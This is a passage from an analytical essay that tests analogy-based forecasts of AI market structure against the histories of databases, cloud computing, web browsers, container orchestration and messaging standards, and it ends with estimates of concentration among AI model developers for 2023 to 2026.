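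Hadoop fared worse. It was an open-source copy of MapReduce, Google's method for dividing a job among many machines, and several start-ups formed to sell it to companies. A 2009 study found that existing data-warehouse systems were faster, which led Google's engineers and database researchers to argue in print. Eight months later, Google announced that it was moving its own web-crawl processing off MapReduce, the method Hadoop's customers had adopted. Demand for Hadoop collapsed during the 2010s, and the three leading vendors had to find something else to sell.

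Stonebraker and Pavlo use this history to predict that relational databases will absorb vector search and make AI's specialized vector databases unnecessary. Vector databases store lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image, so that software can find similar items. Several relational vendors added vector search within a year of ChatGPT's release, whereas they had taken several years to add JSON. Pavlo (2026), in a talk also called *What Goes Around Comes Around... and Around*, presents vector databases as the latest in a series that includes object databases and NoSQL.

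This is a fairly strong forecast by analogy, because the earlier cases come from the same market and in each one established vendors copied the useful feature. But it has no date or probability, and Stonebraker and Pavlo have spent their careers on relational systems. They list as exceptions separate search engines such as Elasticsearch, which are still popular, and the specialized systems that scientists still prefer for large grids of measurements. A company can also do well without displacing relational databases, as MongoDB has, with annual revenue that passed $2 billion in early 2025.

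### One language, many engines

In 2005, the same year as his review with Hellerstein, Stonebraker published "One Size Fits All" with Uğur Çetintemel, which seems to make the opposite forecast. They predicted that the database market would break up into separate engines for different jobs, and that some of these engines might share a common language. Stonebraker had a commercial interest in this outcome, because he co-founded Vertica that year to sell one of the new engines.

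Vertica's product was a column store, a database for analysing large collections of past records. Suppose an analyst needs three columns from a sales table that has 100. A traditional database stores each row together, so it has to read all 100 columns. A column store keeps each column separately and reads only the three. It can also compress the data more, because values in one column tend to be alike.

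Stonebraker and Pavlo report that over the following two decades every vendor active in data warehousing switched to column storage. Newcomers such as Snowflake entered the market with it, as did Amazon and Google. The older row storage remained the usual choice for recording day-to-day transactions, so the market divided as Stonebraker had predicted, at least into these two large parts.

Both of his 2005 forecasts therefore came true, one about the language and the way people organize data, and the other about the software underneath. Whether databases "converged" depends on which of these is meant, and neither forecast covered how many companies would sell them.

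### Oracle's lead

Gartner estimated that Oracle took 48.6 percent of worldwide relational database revenue in 2007 and 48.8 percent in 2011. IBM and Microsoft together had a little under 40 percent. These shares give an HHI above 3,000. Some of the concentration came from acquisitions, such as IBM's purchase of Informix in 2001.

The database market looked settled in 2011, when Oracle held 48.8 percent of it, and the history up to that point best supports a forecast of consolidation. By 2021 Oracle was no longer the largest seller. Gartner's count for that year put Microsoft narrowly first, Amazon close behind and Oracle at about a fifth of the market. That count included databases of every kind, a wider definition than the 2011 figure used, which explains part of Oracle's drop. But Oracle had led the wider market too, with more than a third of it as recently as 2017.

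Revenue figures also exclude most use of MySQL and PostgreSQL, two free, open-source relational databases that appeared in the mid-1990s. PostgreSQL descends from Stonebraker's Postgres. In Stack Overflow's 2018 developer survey, 59 percent used MySQL and 33 percent used PostgreSQL. By 2025 PostgreSQL was first with 56 percent, and MySQL had fallen to 41 percent. Oracle has owned MySQL since 2010, so in 2011 it controlled both the best-selling commercial database and the most popular free one, but it still lost its lead.

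Much of the money from open-source databases goes to companies that did not write them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charge customers for running PostgreSQL on their clouds. Stonebraker and Pavlo warn that if an open-source database becomes popular enough, the big cloud companies may take the profit, and they mention Amazon's public disputes with MongoDB and the developer of Elasticsearch. Free software did weaken Oracle, as supporters of open-weight AI models would expect, but a good part of the gain went to the three very large companies whose clouds run the databases.

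### Computing as a utility

The business writer Nicholas Carr forecast the rise of those firms in his 2005 article "The End of Corporate Computing," before the term "cloud computing" was in common use. He expanded the argument into a book, *The Big Switch*, in 2008.

Carr compared computing with electricity. In 1907 American factories generated about 60 percent of the country's electricity themselves. Then larger turbines and alternating current, which can travel long distances, let central power stations undercut them. The utilities' share rose from 40 percent to 70 percent in 1920 and 80 percent in 1930.

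Carr saw the same waste in companies' own data centres. He cited a study of six such centres in which most of the 1,000 servers used only 10 to 35 percent of their capacity. A central supplier could serve many customers whose busy periods fell at different times, so it would need fewer machines for the same work. He predicted that companies would eventually find the savings too large to resist.

| What Carr expected in 2005 | What had happened by late 2026 |
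|---|---|
| Companies would buy computing from large central suppliers | They spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter |
| Suppliers might be hardware makers such as IBM and Sun, hosting firms, internet companies such as Google "and even Amazon.com", or unknown start-ups | Amazon was first and Google third, while IBM had about 1 percent |
| A supplier would find it hard to dominate while pursuing other business goals | The three largest suppliers all had other huge businesses |
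| Microsoft, Dell, Oracle and SAP faced grave threats | Microsoft was the second-largest cloud supplier and Oracle the fourth |
| Suppliers would buy most components as cheap, generic commodities | Many servers run free software, but Nvidia sells over 90 percent of AI chips |

Carr predicted the direction of change very well. In September 2008, three years after his article, Oracle's chief executive Larry Ellison was still calling talk of the cloud "complete gibberish". Carr's forecast of who would supply cloud computing was less useful, because his list included unknown start-ups and so ruled out almost nobody.

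Carr gave no date for the change, which has been slower than electrification. Utilities produced 70 percent of American electricity about 13 years after the turning point he identified. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2024 that about 85 percent of the world's IT spending was still for equipment on companies' own premises, though he wanted to show investors how much growth was left, and the total may include things that no cloud could replace.

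Carr's mistake about focus is relevant to AI. Google began selling cloud services in 2008 and did not report a quarterly profit from them until 2023. A company that sold only cloud services could hardly have waited that long for a profit, but Google had advertising income. Having another business was an advantage in a market that is so expensive to enter.

### The rebuttal

People selling cloud services liked the comparison with electricity. Nichols (2010), head of cloud strategy at the cloud services company Appirio, used it in *Thomas Edison would have loved cloud computing* to explain the technology to readers of Fortune. *Cloud Computing and Electricity* (Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan, 2010) is the best-known critique of the comparison. Hofmann worked for SAP, which Carr had listed among the companies under threat.

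Brynjolfsson and colleagues' most important objection was that cloud services would not be interchangeable, which would make switching suppliers hard. Electric current is the same whoever generates it, and the rotary converter, a machine from the 1890s, let generators of different types feed one system. They argued that customers of several cloud suppliers had no equivalent and would not get one soon, because a company's data and business processes are not like current.

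That prediction has held for sixteen years. Britain's competition authority investigated the market and reported in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of customers changed cloud provider each year. Narayanan and Kapur also attribute the industry's healthy margins to lock-in.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also doubted that important databases would move to the cloud, because it was hard to spread a database across many machines and still guarantee that every copy agreed. Engineers largely solved this problem in the next decade, and Stonebraker and Pavlo write that relational databases spread across many machines are now thriving in the cloud. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected a stable cloud market to emerge slowly, but the same company has been first for well over a decade.

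Their remaining objections were only partly borne out. They pointed out that a large company could get most of the savings by running its own shared system, as Intel was doing by reducing more than 100 data centres to about 10. Many big firms still keep some computing in-house. They also thought some work would have to stay close to its users because signals take time to travel, and the cloud companies responded by building data centres around the world.

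The rebuttal predicted customers' behavior better than the original analogy did because it identified a cause that was present in electricity but not in computing. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not say how many suppliers there would be or what they would earn, so a reader in 2010 could have agreed with them entirely and still expected either that Amazon would take the whole market or that nobody would make money in it.

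### "Game over" and the race to zero

Many people did expect one of those two outcomes. Satya Nadella told Patel in 2025 that when he was starting work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, investors warned him that Amazon's lead had made cloud computing a winner-take-all market and that it was "game over."

Nadella was recalling conversations from more than a decade earlier, and the story makes him look good. But data published at the time show how someone could have reached that view. Gartner estimated in 2015 that Amazon's customers were using more than ten times as much cloud computing capacity as those of the next 14 suppliers combined, which would be over 90 percent of the total.

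The opposite forecast was that cloud computing would become a commodity. Nadella remembered people pointing to web-hosting companies, which were "not great businesses", and asking why renting out servers on a larger scale would be any better. Falling prices seemed to support this forecast. In March 2014 Google cut its prices by 32 percent for computing and 68 percent for storage. Amazon announced cuts the next day and Microsoft within a week, and commentators wrote of a "race to zero".

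Google's justification for the cut shows why this forecast failed. Google said that hardware costs had been falling by 20 to 30 percent a year but cloud prices by only 8 percent. A supplier's margin shrinks only if its prices fall faster than its costs. Suppose a supplier charges $100 for something that costs it $80, a margin of 20 percent. If the cost falls by 25 percent to $60 and the price by 8 percent to $92, the margin rises to about 35 percent, even though customers pay less.

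Lower prices also brought in new customers. Nadella said Microsoft had sold a little database software in India when customers bought their own servers, and that its cloud business there became far bigger because people could pay for small amounts as they went.

Amazon settled the matter in April 2015, when it first reported results for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Carr put the division's profit margin at 21 percent, though Amazon's figures for that quarter, a profit of $265 million on sales of $1.57 billion, give 17 percent. Both are much higher than the margin in Amazon's retail business. Carr noted that Amazon would have made a large loss without AWS.

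### Shares and profits since then

The table shows Synergy Research Group's estimates of each company's share of spending on cloud infrastructure. The figures for 2015 and 2021 are approximate.

| Period | Amazon (percent) | Microsoft | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| 2021 | 32 | 21 | 10 | 63 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 29 | 20 | 13 | 63 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 26 | 19 | 16 | 61 |

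Amazon held its share for years while the market grew, and Microsoft and Google gained mostly at the expense of smaller suppliers. Mission Critical's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases*, from the start of this period, listed IBM among four leaders. The market has since become 28 times larger, and IBM is no longer among the leaders.

The combined share of the top three depends on what Synergy includes. Synergy Research Group's *Q3 Cloud Spending Up Over $11 Billion from 2021 Despite Major Headwinds* gives 72 percent for public cloud only, which excludes the private systems that suppliers run for individual customers. The gap between CRN's figure of 67 percent for the second quarter of 2026 and the figure of 61 percent for the third is also more likely to come from a difference in definition than from a six-point loss in three months.

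Three firms with 61 percent is less concentrated than people often assume. Adding up the squares of the shares that Haranas lists for the third quarter of 2026 gives an HHI of about 1,350, as in a market of seven equal firms. Akimitsu's figure of 1,410 for the cloud is exactly what the top three's shares in the third quarter of 2025 produce, with every other supplier left out. Both are below the US agencies' threshold of 1,800. (The agencies would probably look at narrower markets, and Amazon and Microsoft have larger shares in some countries.)

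Profits show far more market power than the index does. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports sales and operating income for the same quarter, which give the margins.

| Business | Sales ($ billion) | Operating income ($ billion) | Margin (percent) | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 46.0 | 17.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 11.1 | 36 | 24 |
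| Microsoft's Agents and Infra segment | 76.8 | 40.6 | 53 | 53 |

Microsoft does not publish Azure's profit. It reports a 53 percent margin for a segment that also includes other software, and Azure brings in only 43 percent of that segment's sales, so the margin is a poor measure of cloud profitability. Google's figure also includes its office software.

Amazon lost three points of market share in the year to September 2026 but earned 55 percent more from AWS. The lost share did it little harm because the market grew by 55 percent.

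These margins may not last, because companies deduct the cost of a data centre from operating income gradually over the years they use it, but from cash flow straight away. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over the 12 months to September, mainly because of its investment in AI infrastructure. If demand for AI disappoints, Amazon will still have to deduct those costs from its operating income for years.

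AI has also reopened the cloud market to new suppliers. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had 3 percent of the market in the third quarter, and CoreWeave and Anthropic had 2 percent each. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. So the cloud, the standard example of a settled market, may look different in five years.

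### When a forecaster could have known

The year in the third column is roughly when public evidence became good enough to judge each forecast.

| Forecast | Made | Could be judged by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object databases will replace relational ones | About 1990 | 1999 | The SQL standard took in object features |
| Companies will rent computing from central suppliers | 2005 | 2015 | AWS reported annual sales running at over $6 billion |
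| The database market will split into specialized engines | 2005 | 2012 | IBM, HP and others had bought makers of specialized warehouse systems, and Amazon announced one |
| NoSQL will replace SQL | About 2009 | 2013 | Google had built new SQL databases for its own use |
| Cloud services will not be interchangeable | 2010 | 2015 | AWS was cutting prices and still earning a good margin |
| Amazon will take nearly all of the cloud market | About 2011 | 2018 | Microsoft had about 15 percent and was growing faster |
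| Price cuts will wipe out cloud profits | 2014 | 2015 | The same AWS results |

These forecasts took between one and ten years to judge, and people at the time needed longer than hindsight suggests. In 2013, for example, a supporter of NoSQL could have argued that Google's needs were unusual, and MongoDB's sales were rising quickly. The evidence was public, but it took some expertise to notice which parts mattered.

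There is no row for Oracle because its market share showed no sign of a threat. Gartner's figures for 2007 and 2011 were almost identical. The signs were in the growth of cloud computing and the number of developers using free databases. Someone who had studied only the structure of the database market in 2011, however carefully, would have made a confident but wrong forecast about Oracle, the market leader.

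### What the two cases imply for AI

SQL is a good precedent for standardization, but it also shows that a shared standard doesn't necessarily make it easy to change suppliers. If every AI developer supported the Model Context Protocol, a company could connect its tools to any model, much as it can send a basic SQL query to any relational database. Whether it could leave its supplier would depend on what else it had built. A company that only sends text to a model and reads the reply has little to move, so the database comparison probably exaggerates how hard it would be to switch. If a company's AI agents had stored years of records and working habits with a single supplier, the difficulty would be much closer to what Oracle's customers face.

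Cloud computing supports Amodei's forecast of a few profitable firms better than it supports a forecast of a monopoly or a commodity market. But it does not quite fit his description of three or four players, because the four largest suppliers have 65 percent of the market, less than the 80 percent that seemed a fair reading of his forecast for AI. The cloud's margins also depend on lock-in, so Amodei needs a different explanation for profits in AI, such as lasting differences between models.

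The two cases also overlap, because one change in how companies buy computing helped to produce both outcomes. Oracle lost its lead partly because databases moved to the cloud, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn some of their cloud profits by selling databases. A reference class that includes both markets therefore has fewer than two independent cases.

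## Browsers and containers: what was predicted and what happened

Forecasters who expect AI companies to settle on common interfaces often cite web browsers and software containers. Both industries adopted shared standards, but Netscape and Docker, which popularized the technologies, lost control of them.

### Why Netscape was expected to displace Windows

Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994, and it was soon far ahead of every other. Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen began calling Navigator the next standard platform for computing, according to the history blog The Digital Antiquarian. He described Windows as "a poorly debugged set of device drivers", a remark that The History of the Web dates to early 1995.

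Programs rely on functions that an operating system provides, such as opening a window or saving a file. Windows had the kind of network effect that later helped Android, because users and programs attracted each other. But Navigator offered developers its own functions and ran on more than fifteen operating systems. If developers wrote for Navigator instead, their programs would run on all of those systems and customers would have less reason to buy Windows.

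Microsoft took the threat seriously. In a May 1995 memo that the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted in court, Bill Gates put Netscape's share of browser use at 70 percent and warned that it was trying to "commoditize the underlying operating system". His warning is stronger evidence of the threat than Andreessen's claims, because Andreessen had a company to promote and Gates had reason to hope that Andreessen was wrong.

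Developers could have spotted a weakness in the forecast. Navigator and Java, a programming language designed to run on any computer, together offered fewer than 1,000 functions, while Windows 98 offered nearly 10,000.

### How the leading browser changed

Microsoft responded by giving away its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. It also stopped PC makers from removing the browser and persuaded AOL, then a very large internet provider, to favour it. In February 1998, Microsoft's best model predicted that Internet Explorer would have 60 to 68 percent of browser use in early 2001. AOL's board, which was deciding whether to buy Netscape, saw a forecast that Navigator's share would fall to 35 to 40 percent by late 2000.

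Both forecasts appear in Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson's November 1999 findings of fact in the antitrust case against Microsoft (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). Jackson himself predicted that by January 2001 Internet Explorer's share would be above 60 percent and Navigator's below 40. He was right, but the change was much larger than Microsoft or AOL had expected. In February 2001 the measurement firm WebSideStory put Internet Explorer at 88 percent and Netscape at 12.

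Microsoft's forecast was probably too low because of how it treated new users. In the six months to February 1998, 62 percent of new internet connections used Internet Explorer. As Jackson explained, if a browser's share of new users stays constant, its overall share will slowly approach the same level, which would have put Internet Explorer at about 62 percent. To reach 88 percent, it must have won a growing share of new users, persuaded many Navigator users to switch, or both.

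The two sides in the case disagreed about how Navigator's share had changed. Web traffic data showed it falling from 75 to 56 percent between the first and third quarters of 1997, while a survey cited by Microsoft's economist showed it steady at 55 or 56 percent. Jackson gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions.

| Date | Netscape (percent) | Microsoft | Firefox | Chrome | HHI |
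|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Over 80 | About 5 | – | – | At least 6,400 |
| August 1998 | 48 | 49 | – | – | 4,700 |
| August 2002 | 3 | 96 | – | – | 9,200 |
| January 2010 | – | 55 | 32 | 6 | 4,100 |
| July 2012 | – | 32 | 24 | 34 | 2,800 |
| September 2026 | – | 15 | 6 | 66 | 4,600 |

The first two rows use the court's figures and the third uses WebSideStory's. The others are StatCounter's figures for desktop computers.

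The antitrust case came too late for Netscape. The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, and in 2000 Judge Jackson ruled that the company had broken the law and ordered it to split in two. An appeals court overturned the split in 2001 but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. When another judge approved most of a settlement in November 2002, about 95 percent of web users used Internet Explorer. The case may have made Microsoft more cautious towards later challengers, but no one can observe what it would have done otherwise.

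One of those challengers grew out of Netscape, which had published its browser's source code in 1998. The Mozilla project developed that code into Firefox, released in November 2004. Google released Chrome in September 2008, and it passed Internet Explorer in 2012.

Jackson wrote that consumers were unlikely to leave Windows in large numbers within the next few years. *As Amicus Curiae In Support Of Defendant Microsoft Corporation's Proposed Conclusions*, a brief by the trade group ACT, argued that nobody could know where Linux or hand-held devices would lead. Jackson was right about the next few years, but phones overtook desktop computers for web use in 2016, and few of them ran Windows. ACT had identified the right source of uncertainty but made no forecast that could be tested.

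### The standards that survived

Web pages are written in a common language, HTML, and for most of this history the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was responsible for it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded the W3C in 1994. During the 1990s, Netscape and Microsoft each added features that only their own browser supported, and many websites worked properly in only one of the two.

The browser features that lasted were ones rivals could copy. Netscape created JavaScript, which makes pages interactive, in 1995 and submitted it to a standards body, which published the standard in 1997. Microsoft added a way for a page to fetch new data without reloading, other browsers copied it, and Google used it to build Gmail. Microsoft's ActiveX, which let pages run Windows programs, was tied to Windows and never became a common standard. Because South Korean banks relied on ActiveX, their customers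 had to keep using Internet Explorer for years.

The W3C did not control the process either. In 2004 it was working on a version of HTML incompatible with existing pages, so Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed their own group to extend the old version instead. In 2019 the W3C agreed to let that group maintain the standard.

Netscape was largely right that software would move to the browser, but wrong about who would benefit. People now use email, documents and business software in a browser, and much of that software runs equally well on a Mac or a PC. The shift took more than a decade, and AOL, which had bought Netscape, ended support for its browsers in 2008.

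Browsers themselves earned little. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft adjusted well to the browser but missed search, which became the web's biggest business model. Evidence in a later antitrust case showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari.

The standard is also less independent than it was. Microsoft rebuilt its Edge browser on Google's open-source Chromium code in 2020, and browsers based on Chromium now account for more than 80 percent of desktop use. Developers have less reason to test their sites in other browsers, which gives Google a lot of influence over new features.

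### Three lessons from one market

The lesson that a forecaster would draw from browsers depends on when they look.

| Year | The market then | Apparent lesson | What it would suggest for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Netscape had over 80 percent | The pioneer of a new layer will own it and make the old platform less important | OpenAI wins, and customers stop caring which operating system they use |
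| 2002 | Microsoft had 96 percent | A company that controls distribution can defeat a pioneer | Microsoft, Google or Apple wins by building AI into products people already have |
| 2010 | Microsoft had 55 percent, Firefox 32 and Chrome 6 | Common standards let newcomers break up a monopoly | Several suppliers, including open ones, divide the market |

Each lesson was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Chrome has a 66 percent share in 2026, and the 2002 lesson looks more convincing again because Google advertised Chrome on its search page and included it on Android phones.

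Checking how often the market leader kept its position over eight years makes it harder to pick a single year that supports a favourite conclusion. Netscape had over 80 percent of the browser market in 1996 and under 3 percent in 2004. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had 96 percent in 2002, 55 percent in 2010 and about 7 percent in 2018. Chrome had 66 percent in both 2018 and 2026. The leader kept more than half of the market in two of these four periods, but four periods from a single market are weak evidence.

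The browser market's history is more consistent on standardization. HTML remained the common language as Netscape, Microsoft and Google each led the market in turn, and most simple pages from the 1990s still open today. But in 2002 a forecaster could reasonably have expected Microsoft's version of the web to replace the common one.

### Containers and orchestrators

A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so it can run on different machines. Containers on one machine share its operating system, so they are smaller and start faster than virtual machines, which each have their own. Docker, a San Francisco start-up, made containers popular from 2013.

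A large application may consist of thousands of containers spread over hundreds of machines. An orchestrator is software that decides which machine runs each container, restarts the ones that fail and adds copies when traffic rises. Docker's orchestrator was Swarm. Mesosphere, another start-up, sold one called Marathon, which ran on the open-source system Mesos. Google released Kubernetes in 2014, drawing on more than a decade of running containers in its own data centres. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* (Burns, Grant and colleagues, 2016) describes that experience.

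The industry therefore had two standards to settle, one for the container and one for the orchestrator. People who talked about "Docker winning" did not always say which they meant. Tom Nolle, an analyst who had predicted that Docker would dominate, told TechTarget two years later that he stood by his prediction because he had meant containers, not Swarm.

### What observers predicted

In June 2015 Docker gave its container format to the Open Container Initiative, a new project at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. A month later, in *Kubernetes V1 Released* (2015), Google announced the first full release of Kubernetes, which had more than 400 contributors. Google also said it would help set up the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), another Linux Foundation project, which would take over the software.

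Some people doubted that this would make Kubernetes neutral. Nearly two dozen companies joined at the start, including IBM, Cisco, Docker and Mesosphere, but Darrow (2015) reported the news for Fortune under the headline *Surprise! Google gang backs Google's take on container orchestration*. Business Insider's *Google spearheads an industry group to help developers build web apps* noted that Amazon and Microsoft were missing, so the foundation could be seen as a way to promote Google's cloud. The head of CoreOS, a container start-up, told Business Insider that giving up the code was a sign of good faith.

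Predictions over the next two years varied widely.

| Prediction | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies will build container systems without depending on Docker | June 2015 | They did, mostly around Kubernetes |
| OpenStack, open-source software for running a private cloud, will absorb orchestration | About 2015 | OpenStack added support for it, but Kubernetes became the common layer |
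| Many organizations will use several container tools | March 2016 | True in 2017, but most later settled on Kubernetes |
| Docker will win containers but lose orchestration | September 2016 | Docker adopted Kubernetes 13 months later |

The journalist Scott Fulton made the first prediction, recalling in *After Kubernetes’ Victory, Its Former Rivals Change Tack* (2020) that he had written that IBM, Microsoft and others could now build their own systems "without owing Docker so much as a kiss goodbye". The Next Platform reported that OpenStack supporters planned to add orchestration to their own software.

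OStatic's *Docker and Kubernetes* (2016) made the prediction about several tools. It also reported tests, submitted by Docker, in which Swarm was up to five times more efficient than Kubernetes. The results did little to help Swarm. Fulton recalls that many analysts thought Swarm was technically better for many tasks, and even more thought it was easier to use.

Matt Asay, a technology columnist, made the fourth prediction in InfoWorld (2016). He wrote that the industry seemed to be settling on Kubernetes because Docker had blocked competitors from working together on its standard. He expected Docker to lose orchestration unless it could turn Swarm into a true industry effort. The article also appeared on TechCentral.ie as *Is Kubernetes winning the container war?*

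Asay's prediction was the best of the four because it treated the container format and the orchestrator as separate contests and named a condition that could have changed the result. But Asay gave no date or probability, so we can't calculate a Brier score for it.

Most people in the industry were much less certain. Bryan Cantrill, an executive at the cloud company Joyent, asked people at a Kubernetes conference in late 2015 whether confusion over container tools had peaked. Cantrill (2015) wrote that everyone he spoke to thought it was nowhere near its peak. Yet Forrester's *Kubernetes (K8s)*, written after Mesos had nearly shut down, described Kubernetes' victory as having "long seemed inevitable".

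### How quickly the industry converged

Surveys at the time were a poor guide. The container company Platform9 polled nearly 300 people at Docker's conference in June 2016 and found the most interest in Swarm. Eighteen months later it polled over 200 people at a Kubernetes conference, and its *Enterprise Kubernetes* (2017) reported that 69 percent used Kubernetes, 24 percent Swarm and 16 percent Mesos. Some of that change was real, but much of it probably came from polling a different crowd.

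Other surveys suggested a close contest. In April 2017, Portworx (2017) found that 43 percent of its respondents used Kubernetes, but that 32 percent of the Kubernetes users also used Swarm. That August, Bitnami (2017) reported that business use of Kubernetes had grown by 115 percent and business use of Mesos by 100 percent. Even in May 2018, SiliconANGLE's *Software container adoption jumps as deployments scale up* (2018) described usage data in which Marathon was the most popular orchestrator for the largest deployments, so a prediction based on what big customers used would have picked the wrong product.

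Suppliers' decisions were more informative. Microsoft had been Docker's partner, but it adopted Kubernetes for its cloud and hired Brendan Burns, one of the creators of Kubernetes. Red Hat built its main cloud product around Kubernetes. On 17 October 2017, Docker announced that it would support Kubernetes alongside Swarm, as eWeek reported. Amazon introduced a managed Kubernetes service the following month. Asay (2017) declared in *These two vendors are most likely to bring Kubernetes containers* that Kubernetes had won and that the question now was who would "win Kubernetes".

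Docker announced support for Kubernetes 27 months after Kubernetes's first full release, whereas SQL took 16 years to go from Codd's relational design to a formal standard. Sysdig's *2019 Container Usage Report* found that Mesos's own software for running containers had almost disappeared among Sysdig's customers. CNCF (2026) reports that 82 percent of organizations using containers now run Kubernetes in production, up from 66 percent in 2023.

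### Who made money from Kubernetes

Google created Kubernetes, but more Kubernetes users ran it on Amazon's cloud than on Google's. In a CNCF survey described in AIwire's *Containers Marching to Production, Survey Finds* (2017), 59 percent of respondents ran Kubernetes on Amazon's cloud and 33 percent on Google's, before Amazon's managed Kubernetes service was available to customers. The following year, the shares were 51 and 32 percent (CNCF, 2018).

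Respondents could choose more than one cloud, and these surveys don't measure revenue, but they do show that Amazon could earn money from a rival's software as soon as its own customers adopted it. Amazon and Google each charge a standard fee of 10 cents an hour, or $876 a year, to manage a Kubernetes cluster, and the machines in a sizeable cluster cost far more. Google could still gain, because a customer whose software runs on Kubernetes can leave Amazon more easily.

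Docker earned much less. In late 2019 it sold Docker Enterprise, its core commercial product, to Mirantis, a company that supported OpenStack and Kubernetes. Docker survived by selling tools to software developers, and investors valued it at $2.1 billion in 2022. IBM had paid $34 billion for Red Hat, though most of Red Hat's revenue came from other software, mainly its version of Linux.

Docker's container format is still used almost everywhere, but once the format was open, anybody could run Docker's containers without paying Docker. Docker's founder, Solomon Hykes, said in 2017 that orchestration would become a commodity over time. Asay disagreed, but Hykes was right about the orchestration software, which is free. The profit went to companies that run that software for customers.

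### When one interface wins

It helped HTML and Kubernetes that no single company owned either outright, that both were cheap to adopt, and that large companies had something to gain from sharing them. Several of their rivals lacked one or more of these advantages. The table applies these conditions to seven contests.

| Interface | Neutral owner | Cheap to adopt | Most large suppliers gained from sharing it | Result |
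|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | Yes | Yes | Yes | Became the standard |
| ActiveX | No, Microsoft | Only on Windows | No | Faded |
| Kubernetes | Yes, from 2015 | Free but complex | Yes | Became the standard |
| Swarm | No, Docker | Yes | No | Lost |
| Mesos | Yes | Free but complex | No | Lost |
| OpenStack | Yes | Free but complex | No, the three biggest clouds stayed out | Used mainly in private clouds |
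| XMPP (messaging) | Yes | Yes | No | Messaging stayed split |

Mesos is the most useful comparison with Kubernetes. It was free to use and belonged to a non-profit, the Apache Software Foundation. It was older than Kubernetes and had worked well at companies such as Twitter and Apple. But Mesosphere was the only company that depended on its success, while IBM, Red Hat, Microsoft and Google all came to sell products built on Kubernetes. A neutral owner, such as the foundation to which Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol in 2025, is therefore not enough by itself to make a technology the standard.

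Comparing OpenStack with Kubernetes suggests why large suppliers join some standards and avoid others. OpenStack offered a common way to rent out computing power, which was what Amazon sold. If customers had adopted it, they could have switched suppliers easily. Kubernetes runs on rented machines, so Amazon could support it and still charge for the machines.

Messaging apps are a good test because the other two conditions held. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's standards, published XMPP in 2004 as an open protocol that lets people on different services exchange messages. Google's chat service used it to let people message users of other services, but Google dropped this feature when it began moving users to a new app in 2013. WhatsApp built its service on a modified version of XMPP and never opened it to outsiders.

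The main asset of a messaging company is the number of people who can be reached only through its app. WhatsApp has more than three billion users, so connecting to a smaller rival would mostly help the rival. Users also have little reason to demand a common standard, because they can install several free apps. Europe's Digital Markets Act now requires the largest services to connect with rivals that ask, and WhatsApp began doing so with two small apps in late 2025. Apple added the phone industry's newer texting standard, RCS, to the iPhone in 2024 but kept iMessage for messages between its own customers.

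Email became a common standard partly because people were using its protocol widely before any company had a large private network to protect. The timing of a standard may therefore matter as much as who owns it.

The table is much easier to fill in with hindsight. In July 2015 Amazon had its own orchestrator and had not joined the foundation, so a forecaster would probably have put "No" in the fourth column for Kubernetes and predicted a split market. Amazon joined in August 2017, after many of its customers had started running Kubernetes on its machines.

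## The AI industry from 2023 to 2026, scored against the comparisons

The market for AI models is only a few years old, so few of the forecasts based on analogies can be judged yet. But the evidence since 2023 already counts against some of them, particularly the forecasts of a single winner and of very thin margins.

### Concentration among model developers

Du estimated the HHI of the market for access to language models at five points between early 2023 and early 2026.

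| Quarter | HHI | Equal firms with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

All five figures are above 1,800, the current US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

OpenAI accounted for the whole decline in the index. Its share fell from 65 to 34 percent, which cut its squared share by 3,069 points, from 4,225 to 1,156. The index fell by only 2,472 points because the other developers' contribution rose from 333 to 930. DeepSeek, for example, went from nothing to a 13 percent share within 18 months. The combined share of the four largest developers fell much less than OpenAI's, from about 95 to 81 percent.

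The decline has also slowed, from 1,343 points in the first year to 925 in the second and 204 in the third. If the index keeps falling at the latest pace, it will not reach 1,800 until the middle of 2027.

Du had no sales data and estimated market shares from proxies, which the study lists as a limitation. Its sources were list prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models, and 62 prices from vendors' pages and industry reports. The direction of change is probably right, since OpenAI had few serious competitors in early 2023, but the exact figures are less reliable.

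Akimitsu measured concentration in other ways and got very different answers.

| What the shares measure | Date | HHI | Largest share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated sales, by developer (Du) | Early 2026 | 2,086 | OpenAI, 34 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, by developer | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 19 |
| Leading models released, by developer | 2025 | About 490 | – |
| Leading models released, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | – |
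| Tokens on OpenRouter, by country | July 2026 | About 5,450 | China, 66 |

The last HHI is a calculation from Akimitsu's figures of 66 percent for Chinese developers and 33 percent for American ones.

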